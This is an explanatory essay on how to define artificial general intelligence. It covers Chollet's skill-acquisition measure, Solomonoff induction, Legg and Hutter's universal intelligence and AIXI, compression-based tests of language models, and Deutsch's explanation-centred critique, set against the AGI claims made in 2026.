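# Is general intelligence the ability to find unanticipated patterns? The debate over defining AGI, and how generality differs from narrow superhuman skill

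## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose competence is not limited to particular tasks. Writers usually explain the idea by contrasting specialized programs with people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, could only play chess. Today's chess engines can beat any human but are just as limited. An ordinary person plays chess far worse than these engines, but could probably learn an unfamiliar board game from its rulebook in an afternoon and play it passably. Nearly everyone who writes about AGI agrees that the person can do something the engine cannot, but they disagree about how to describe it and whether any machine can do it yet.

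People often describe general intelligence as the ability to find unanticipated patterns in data. The wording has no known single author, and people who hold versions of this view do not all mean the same thing. A pattern, or regularity, is structure that makes data shorter to describe or easier to predict than random data. For example, water levels in a harbour look random until someone notices that they follow the moon. The word "unanticipated" is harder to explain and requires some vocabulary from machine learning.

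### Training, and what lies beyond it

Engineers usually train modern AI systems instead of writing out their abilities by hand. A training procedure makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the system until its outputs on a set of examples, called the training data, come close to the right ones. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), uses the example of software that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Engineers train the software on many labelled pictures, but they need it to classify new pictures that have no labels. Generalization is the term researchers use for success on cases outside the training data.

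A new picture is easier to classify when it comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A distribution is the source of the examples and how often each kind appears in it. If the new photographs show the same sorts of animals as the old ones, at the same size and in about the same proportions, they come from the same distribution, and a well-trained classifier will handle them. A pencil sketch of a cat comes from a different distribution, and the classifier may fail on it. Some programs have nothing to generalize. Chollet gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible continuation. No position can be new to it, so he does not count this as generalization.

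Engineers build or train a narrow system for a single task or a small family of tasks. Narrow superhuman skill means performing such a task better than the best humans, and it implies no competence outside that task. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) treats level of intelligence and generality as separate dimensions. It classes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) as general but barely articulate. Some would dispute that description of the language models, but the calculator is enough to show that outperforming every human at a task does not make a system general.

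### New to whom?

Whether a pattern is unanticipated depends on who failed to anticipate it. It may be new to the system because nothing in its training contained it, new to the people who designed the system, or new to every human expert.

Chollet separated a system's experience from its developer's by defining two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered before. Developer-aware generalization is the ability of a system, whether or not it learns, to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered before.

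Chollet explains the difference with two ways of building an image classifier. In the first, an engineer trains a learning algorithm on a set of images, and the error rate on images outside that set measures system-centric generalization. The engineer may have built useful knowledge about the images into the algorithm, and the error rate doesn't separate the effect of that knowledge from what the system learned. In the second, the engineer studies a "development set" of images and writes fixed rules by hand. The resulting program learns nothing, so every image is new to it, including those the engineer studied. It would be odd to credit the program with generalizing to those, so a fair test uses images the engineer has not seen. Chollet adds that the two notions coincide if the developer is counted as part of the system.

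This distinction matters for judging programs such as ANALOGY, which the computer scientist Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A given puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans already knew the type. Chollet thinks that in such cases the developers solve the abstract problem themselves and then write the solution as code. So although ANALOGY looks clever by the system-centric standard, most of the cleverness is Evans's by the developer-aware one.

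A situation can also be new to a large language model's developers but well covered in its training text, because they have not read most of that text. Developer-aware generalization requires the situation to be new to both the developers and the model, which makes it the stricter standard but hard for outsiders to check.

Novelty to all human experts is different again, because it depends on what humans already know as much as on the machine. Greg Brockman gave an example that nearly meets this standard in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). With a month left before a deadline, OpenAI's engineers kept one of their models working on improvements to a chip design without reading what it had changed. The result was useful, but the engineers had foreseen much of it. When they read the changes, they found a number of optimizations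 that were already on their own list and that they would never have got to.

A possible example of finding an unanticipated pattern came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that the claim still awaited independent verification, though Andrew Sutherland of MIT told them that he had verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other such checks. If the proof holds, it is new to every expert, but mathematicians have suspected the pattern it confirms for more than 150 years, so anyone who calls the result unanticipated has to specify whether they mean the proof or the pattern.

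This last sense should not be a condition of intelligence. A child who works out alone that two odd numbers always add up to an even number has found a pattern that every adult around her could have told her, but few people would think her less intelligent for that.

### A surprising move and an unfamiliar game

The question also leaves unclear whether the pattern or the task must be unanticipated. Suppose a chess engine wins by giving up its queen in a position where no grandmaster would have considered it. The move exploits a regularity in chess that surprised everyone, including the engine's designers. But the task is the one they built the engine for, with the same board, legal moves and definition of a win. If someone sets up a different game, the engine cannot begin to find its patterns, however simple they are.

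"Unanticipated patterns" can mean unexpected patterns within a familiar task, such as a queen sacrifice in chess, or patterns in an unfamiliar task, such as a new game. Narrow systems like chess engines passed the test long ago under the first reading but fail it completely under the second, so people who disagree about whether an engine passes can both be right.

Chollet calls handling new points from a known distribution, within a known task, local generalization or robustness. He includes success on new levels of CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, video games in which researchers test a system on levels that were absent from its training. He doesn't count a new level as a new task, because it is a fresh sample from a known distribution. A domestic robot that could walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test he credits to Wozniak, would show broader generalization. Its designers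 could not have foreseen every kitchen, although the domain stays the same. The most general systems would handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before. In 2019 he knew of no examples except biological ones.

He presents this as a spectrum, which seems right, because there is no clear boundary between a variation on an old task and a new one. Chess on a board with one extra column is presumably a variation, but it is less clear whether checkers is a new task for a chess player. Anyone who claims that a machine has mastered an unfamiliar task should explain how different it was from the tasks the machine had practised, and honest people can disagree about that.

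### Two older ideas of intelligence

The disagreement is as old as the field. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do what "would require intelligence if done by humans". Chollet contrasts this with a view associated with another founder, John McCarthy, that AI is about getting machines to handle new tasks that they "have not been prepared for beforehand". That wording is a paraphrase by José Hernández-Orallo, who specializes in evaluating AI, and Chollet notes that McCarthy himself expected generality to come from better knowledge bases.

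Deep Blue satisfies Minsky's definition, since championship chess takes intelligence in a human, but it fails McCarthy's. Chollet thinks the first result rests on an inference from skill to intelligence that is sound for people but not for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other skills. A program can play the same moves without that ability. He concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

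Defenders of AI have long suspected critics of changing the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described an "AI effect", in which each time someone got a computer to do something that had seemed to need thought, such as playing good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. Chollet replies that people confuse a process with its product, and that the intelligence a chess program displays belongs to the researchers who made it. This is persuasive for Deep Blue, whose makers put a great deal of chess knowledge into it by hand. It is less obviously right for a program that learns chess by playing against itself, because its makers supply the rules and a learning method but none of the strategy.

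Psychologists make a similar distinction. Raymond Cattell's theory, which Chollet dates to 1971, separates fluid ability, roughly the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, which is what a person has already learned, such as reading and writing. A system could meet Minsky's definition with crystallized skill alone, but McCarthy's requires something like fluid ability. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman had observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others that seem unrelated, and he proposed a single underlying factor of general intelligence, known as *g*.

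It is risky to treat *g* as proof that general intelligence exists or as a ready-made measure for machines. Spearman's factor summarizes differences among people, all of whom can learn a new board game, and does not identify what separates them from Deep Blue. Intelligence tests also rest on the assumption that the person taking them has not practised for the test, and Evans's program shows how easily that assumption fails for a machine.

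### The claims of September 2026

These distinctions took on some practical importance on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He did not say which definition he meant. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler himself thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

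Brockman had at least two definitions of AGI to draw on. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company did not formally claim in its launch materials to have met that definition. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman leaned toward a different one, saying that the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. A system could do well by one definition and badly by the other.

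Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

Huang had made such a claim before. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI for him as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang said it had already been achieved. Jacobs (2026) reported in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last, and put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent. Fridman's definition may be a poor one, but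 it gave listeners something to check, which Huang's September statement did not.

Agreement on the facts would not settle the question either. After Alpöge's announcement in November, Elon Musk said that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports one reader's reply that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. Musk judged the machine by what it had achieved, LeCun judged it by how much practice it needed, and the reader disputed when the teenager's practice began.

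This debate involves three competing views of general intelligence. Under the pattern-finding definition, a system is generally intelligent if it can discover or learn patterns that neither it nor its designers had prepared for. Under the breadth definition, it is generally intelligent if it performs well across a wide range of tasks, however it came to do so. The third view is that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence.

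## Intelligence as finding the shortest description of data

The pattern-finding definition has an exact mathematical form, whose foundations date from the 1960s. It starts from a definition of a pattern. The string "01" repeated 500 times is 1,000 characters long, but an instruction of about 20 characters, "print 01 500 times", reproduces it. If you toss a coin 1,000 times and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the shortest program for the resulting string will almost certainly contain the whole string and just print it.

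Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bits can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. This is because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string.

The length of the shortest program that reproduces a string is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write it as

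$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where *x* is the string, *p* is a program, ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits and *U* is the reference machine, the general-purpose computer that runs it. A string has a pattern if its description length is well below its own length, and to find the pattern is to find a shorter program. Whether anyone has noticed the pattern makes no difference. The first million binary digits of pi look like coin flips to ordinary statistical tests, yet a short program computes them.

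### Predicting with every program at once

A short program is useful because it also predicts data that have not arrived yet. Legg and Hutter use a question typical of intelligence tests, which asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone expects 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of *k*, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data, and people pick the simpler one, following Occam's razor.

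Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a complete method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction:

1. List every program that the reference machine can run.
2. Strike out each program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
4. For each symbol that could come next, add up the weights of the programs that predict it. The symbol's share of the total is its probability.

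In symbols, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives them, the total weight behind a string *x* is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where *x*\* means any output that begins with *x*. The probability that *a* comes next is M(*xa*)/M(*x*).

Suppose that only two programs fit the data, one of 5 bits and one of 15 bits. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768, so the shorter one is favoured by 1,024 to 1. If the shorter program predicts a 0 and the longer one predicts a 1, the forecast is 0 with a probability of about 99.9%. If the next bit is a 1, the 5-bit program is ruled out and the 15-bit program has all the weight. Enough long programs can also outweigh a short one, since 1,024 different 15-bit programs that predict a 1 exactly balance a single 5-bit program that predicts a 0. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to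 the field, traces this practice of keeping every explanation that fits back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus.

Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that for any sequence a program can generate without randomness, the method makes a limited number of wrong predictions, and the limit depends on the sequence's description length. If a 30-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most about 30 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

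Solomonoff induction makes the word "unanticipated" more definite. Nobody has to specify which regularities to look for, because the method starts with every pattern that a computer could produce and gives each one a weight above zero. In a sense, then, no such pattern is unanticipated. On this view, a narrow system is one that starts with very few hypotheses.

### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence without acting on it, but Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence for agents, which are systems that act. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the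 guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change the guess.

Their measure of universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
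- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's description length, so the factor 2 to the power of −*K*(μ) makes simple environments count for more.

Deep Blue does badly by this measure because it earns nearly all the reward available in chess but very little anywhere else. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits (a made-up figure), perfect play would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to its score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations, because the learner can exploit trivial patterns in many simple environments. They aren't sure that people would do very well either. Much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might compare well with it.

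In 2000, Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It combines Solomonoff induction with planning. At each step, AIXI weights every computable environment that fits its experience by simplicity, calculates the expected reward of each course of action across all of them, and chooses the one with the highest.

The measure defines intelligence as much by breadth as by pattern-finding. Its weights come from the theory of patterns, but an agent's score depends only on its performance. Legg and Hutter accept that a huge look-up table of precomputed answers would deserve a high score if it worked, and their formula, unlike Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, does not lower the score for built-in knowledge. The breadth and pattern-finding definitions agree here because no machine of realistic size could do well in so many environments without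 finding their regularities.

### An intelligence test built from programs

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had tried to turn the theory into a usable test in 1998. The questions in their C-test (the C stands for comprehension) look like the letter series in ordinary intelligence tests. In the series a, d, g, j, the next letter is m. In the harder series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, the next letter is g. Two series alternate there, one going backwards from a through z and the other going forwards in steps of two. The C-test rated difficulty in a new way. Test-makers usually find out how hard a question is by trying it on people. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado generated each series with a program in a tiny programming language and rated it by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, with an allowance for running time. The first series scores 9 and the second 12.

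They also required every question to have one defensible answer. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. If the rule is "the *n*th letter *n* times", the next letter is c. If the rule is "one a, then each later letter twice", it is d. The two rules are about equally long, so the test excludes the question.

Legg and Hutter call people's results on the C-test "intuitively reasonable", but criticize the test for measuring only passive prediction. Using it on machines raises another problem, because its makers found the shortest programs by going through the possibilities in order, and a program that did nothing else would presumably get an excellent score. Such a program would be a narrow system built for one kind of test, like Evans's program for geometric puzzles.

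### Compression in language models

Any system that predicts data well can also compress it, because a suitable code uses fewer bits for more probable characters. If a model gives the next character a probability of 1/2, the code can record it in one bit, while a character with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Before large language models, Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with a test of text compression. At the time of Legg and Hutter's paper, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, compared with about 1 bit for people, who can use their knowledge of the world to guess what comes next.

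Language models gave researchers much stronger predictors to try. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, to compress images and recorded speech. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. Engineers designed PNG and FLAC around the regularities they expected in images and sound, so this result looks like a general system beating narrow ones at patterns outside its own training.

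Later work makes the result less impressive. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to a wider range of recordings, using the smaller models Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and FLAC compressed the files more than the models did in nearly every case. On 8-bit recordings of birds, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold, while the language models shrank them about fourfold. The models did clearly better than FLAC on one set of 8-bit speech recordings. The two studies used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that skill at text carries over to some kinds of data and not to others.

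The model's own size is a bigger problem for anyone who takes description length literally. A true description includes everything needed to reproduce the data, and 70 billion parameters at two bytes each come to 140 gigabytes. Unless the archive is enormous, the model plus the compressed files will be far larger than the originals. Delétang and colleagues measured how well a trained model predicts, which leaves out most of what it took to acquire that ability.

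Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether models that compress text better are also more capable. They took a model's average score on a range of benchmarks as its intelligence and found that it rose roughly linearly with compression. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested models for writing software, using code the models had not seen before, and found a logarithmic relationship instead. Both results support a close link between compression and capability, though the relationship may not always be linear, but they can't show that compression *is* intelligence. An average over benchmarks measures breadth, so the correlation means that the compression and breadth definitions rank these models similarly. One reason may be that larger models with more training tend to do better at both.

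*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* makes the stronger theoretical claim stated in its title. One way to check such claims is to use a world small enough that the ideal prediction can be computed. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this with a five-instruction programming language and a cap on program length. As in Solomonoff's method, a program of length *n* gets weight 2⁻ⁿ.

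Hernández-Orallo has also revived the C-test, this time with language models as the reference machines. His new questions draw on general knowledge. One series begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the pattern is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". To rate a question, he looks for the hint with the fewest bits that enables a small language model to continue the series correctly. A hint takes few bits if the model assigns its words a high probability given the series. The rating is the number of bits in the hint plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (chunks of text) that the model processes. If the model needs no hint, the rating is just the logarithm.

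With one small model as the reference machine, 51 of 151 generated questions passed all the checks. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models, and the success rate fell as the rating rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities on this scale also correlated fairly well (+0.76) with their scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate dropped below one third at about 190 bits, and the hardest question was rated 380. So a weak model can help write questions that a much stronger one fails.

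These are good results for a test whose difficulty ratings come from theory, but the test has only 51 questions, and few of them are at the difficult end. A much cruder measure, how improbable the visible part of the series was under the reference model, already gave a correlation of −0.68. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the success is due to the theory of short programs and how much to strange-looking questions tending to be difficult.

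### Nobody can compute it

No general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given string. One could run every program shorter than one already known to produce the string and see what each prints, but some will run forever, and no method can always tell these from programs that are merely slow. A search can find a short program, which sets an upper limit on the description length, but it can't in general prove that no shorter one exists. The same problem affects Solomonoff induction, the universal intelligence measure and AIXI.

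Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they instead defined it by a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to have the right definition and improve the tests.

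In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test. The C-test avoids the problem of uncomputability by using a quantity due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 20 bits, and a program that never finishes has no finite score.

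The analogy with randomness is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but it leaves out how anyone could find patterns in a reasonable time. The best general search for a program of n bits can take up to 2ⁿ times as long as running the program, so finding a pattern with a 100-bit program could require about 10³⁰ runs. People find patterns of that size because they don't search blindly. Legg and Hutter consider it superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in the definition, since a vastly more powerful computer would not be less intelligent for being wasteful. That seems right about such a computer, but all the systems whose intelligence is in dispute have limited resources, and much of the difference between them may lie in how they avoid the search.

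### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A machine with a built-in instruction for printing a particular random-looking string would give that string a very short description. The standard reply is that one general-purpose machine can imitate another using a translation program, so switching machines changes description lengths by at most the length of the translator, however long the data are. According to Leike, switching machines also adds only a constant number of mistakes in prediction.

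Agents don't have this protection against a bad choice of reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some choices make AIXI misbehave drastically and that it may never recover. A predictor sees what comes next whether or not its prediction was right, so it can correct its mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial weights heavily favour a world in which any action except sitting still ends all future rewards, it will sit still and never observe anything that shows it was wrong.

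This is a severe problem for the measure, because changing the reference machine can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and the score of any computable way of behaving, however stupid, arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter, who helped invent the measure, co-authored this result.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of reference machine matters only for short sequences, and that one can make a short sequence long by putting everything already known in front of it. This works well for prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI does better if it sometimes explores actions it doesn't currently rate best, but this leaves open which machine should set the scores. Leike points out that the obvious ways of defining a "natural" reference machine only move the choice to another machine.

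Hernández-Orallo openly chooses a language model as the reference machine, so a description is short if it is easy to express in terms of human culture. He lists the bias toward English and Western culture as a limitation and suggests using other models for other cultures. This approach is sensible for a test, but it gives up on a measure that favours no particular point of view. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. It supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments.

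### Predicting well and acting well

A system could find every pattern in its data and still behave foolishly. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward each turn. Climbing brings nothing, but sliding down on the next turn brings 16 times as much as resting would have. An agent that predicts all of this perfectly but always chooses the largest reward on the next turn will stay at the bottom, because it plans only one turn ahead.

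In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six kinds of definition and finds those based on predictive ability the most promising. Chen objects, however, that predictive ability does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits, and proposes adding "gainability", the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

Finding patterns is at best part of general intelligence in anything that acts, because an agent must also decide which data to collect, and passively receiving a sequence involves no such decision. Someone who equates intelligence with prediction can reply that a good predictor needs only a goal and a way of comparing possible actions to become an agent, which is how Hutter constructs AIXI. But AIXI's problem with exploration suggests that these additions are not enough. Finding patterns may still be what makes an agent's intelligence general,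 because the accuracy of its predictions limits how good its plans can be.

### Explanations instead of patterns

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, rejects this approach. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argued that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought researchers had made no progress toward it because they had the wrong theory of knowledge. In his view, people are distinguished by "the ability to create new explanations". Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, not by deriving theories from data.

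Deutsch gives an example that readers of the forum LessWrong discussed in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. On thousands of consecutive days he saw calendars on which the year began with 19. Then one day it began with 20, and he was not surprised. If he had just extended the pattern, he would have expected 19 again.

This refutes a crude idea of pattern-finding, but not Solomonoff's method. One LessWrong commenter replied that the method considers every hypothesis and does not merely project the last few observations forward. A program that counts years by ordinary arithmetic fits all the old calendars and predicts 2000, and it is short for someone who has seen other things counted. Another commenter added that people never see dates in isolation from everything else they know.

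Deutsch also requires a good explanation to be "hard to vary", a standard that *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) applies to AI. Suppose someone explains the tides by a sea god who breathes twice a day. If high water came three times a day, the god could breathe three times, so the story explains nothing. The theory of gravity can't be adjusted this way. Description length captures some of this difference, because each detail of the god's breathing has to go into the program separately, whereas a single law of gravity also covers falling apples and the orbits of planets. Given enough varied data, a good explanation should usually be a short program too.

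Solomonoff's method is much less useful for understanding where explanations come from, because its list already contains every hypothesis and it never has to invent one. Deutsch gives the example of a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravity. If its programmers listed the acceptable explanations in advance, he argues, its answer would not be new, because they would have had to create it themselves. Chollet similarly requires that a situation be new to the developers as well as to the system. Deutsch therefore agrees with the pattern-finders that intelligence must handle the unanticipated, but he rejects their view that it does so by finding patterns in data. One LessWrong commenter proposed generating hypotheses at random and testing them against experiments. Another raised the problem of search again, objecting that testing every possible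 program is unworkable.

Deutsch has since added that thinking is primarily about choosing one's motivations. He was responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had proposed testing whether a future model could solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would be convinced by a model that did this. Someone who measures intelligence by description length would presumably be convinced by the theory alone, if it was short and its predictions held up, even if people had chosen the problem.

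## Intelligence as learning what the designers did not prepare for

Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a huge table of precomputed answers would get a high score if it worked. Chollet thinks such a table deserves almost no credit. His measure uses the same mathematics of description length, but it scores how a system acquired its skill and discounts whatever its makers gave it.

### Two ways to buy skill

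He argues that anyone with enough resources can "buy" any level of skill at a known task without making a machine intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge. An engineer can write a chatbot by listing questions customers might ask and typing an answer to each. With a long enough list, the chatbot will look capable, but nobody expects it to answer a question the engineer left out.

The other way is to add training data. This is harder to recognize as a shortcut, because the system does learn. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores each training situation in a table with the right response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and gives its response. It generalizes a little, since the match need not be exact, but how far it generalizes depends only on the rule for judging similarity. A larger table therefore makes the program more skilful without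 helping it cope with anything different. Such a program could master any video game, because the game can supply as many training situations as needed.

His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. A human champion who kept losing to the same trick would presumably have changed tactics.

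In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use to play chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Because researchers knew chess only from human players, they assumed that a machine would need the same abilities, but Deep Blue did without most of them.

Skill can also mislead us about intelligence in people. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe two college students who practised remembering strings of digits. A typical adult can remember about seven. After some 250 hours of practice the students reached 68 and 82, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such training hardly helps with anything else. In one study, practice with digits did not improve memory for letters, and practice with digits on a screen did not even improve memory for spoken digits. A digit span of 82 still shows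 that a student can learn, which is enough to distinguish the student from Deep Blue. But we can infer little from it about how intelligent the student is unless we also know about the 250 hours of practice.

### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Chollet bases his reply to the "AI effect" on this argument. He quotes a writer named Reed, who complained that people would consider him highly bright if he beat the world chess champion, but that they stop calling a machine intelligent once they know how it does the same.

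Chollet accepts that people do this but thinks they are right to. In his view, the critics kept the same standard and were correcting a bad inference from human champions to machines.

The argument also lets critics dismiss any future success by a machine, because they can always decide afterwards that its skill came from built-in knowledge or training. To be fair, they should say beforehand how much of each they will allow and what result would convince them. Chollet tries to do this with a formula and a set of puzzles called ARC.

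### Degrees of generalization

These systems all fail when something changes, so Chollet ranks systems by how much change they can handle. The lowest of his four degrees is no generalization, as in a tic-tac-toe program that can never meet a new position. Playing new levels of a familiar video game requires only local generalization, working in a stranger's kitchen requires broad generalization, and handling entirely new tasks requires extreme generalization.

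The table of stored responses stays at the local level however large it grows. In 2019 Chollet thought the deep learning systems of the time were much like this table, and that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level. He allowed that later methods might generalize further, but said beating people at another game would not be enough to show this.

People reach the extreme level of generalization in both of his senses. They adapt quickly to situations that are new to them personally, and they can handle subjects such as linear algebra that none of their ancestors encountered while the human brain was evolving.

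### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Roughly, each task contributes skill times generalization, divided by priors plus experience. The full version, with slightly simplified symbols, is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

- *T* is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks over which the formula takes an average.
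- θ is the level of skill that counts as success at the task, and ω is how much the person doing the measuring values that success.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning everything that passes between the system and the task during training, and *p* is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead to success, so a system that succeeds half the time gets half the credit.
- *GD* is generalization difficulty, *P* is priors and *E* is experience.

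The last three all depend on *S*, the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Write *K*(*S* | *x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it has *x* as input, and *A*₀ for the system before training. Then

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{K(S)}, \qquad P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)}{K(S)}$$

where *S*<sub>train</sub> is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases. Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system already contains at the start. Generalization difficulty is the fraction that is still missing when you have both the untrained system and the best summary of its training. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives at each step and did not already have, added up over all the steps and divided by *K*(*S*).

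Deep Blue's initial program already contains a solution for chess, so generalization difficulty is close to zero and chess adds almost nothing to its score. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly lowers a system's score, because *P* counts only what helps with the solution. A fast learner's score also doesn't fall when it repeats lessons it has already learned.

A program that learned chess very efficiently but could learn nothing else would get an excellent score if the scope contained only chess. Efficiency alone therefore can't make a system general, so Chollet has to include a wide range of tasks in the scope, just as Legg and Hutter have to include a wide range of environments.

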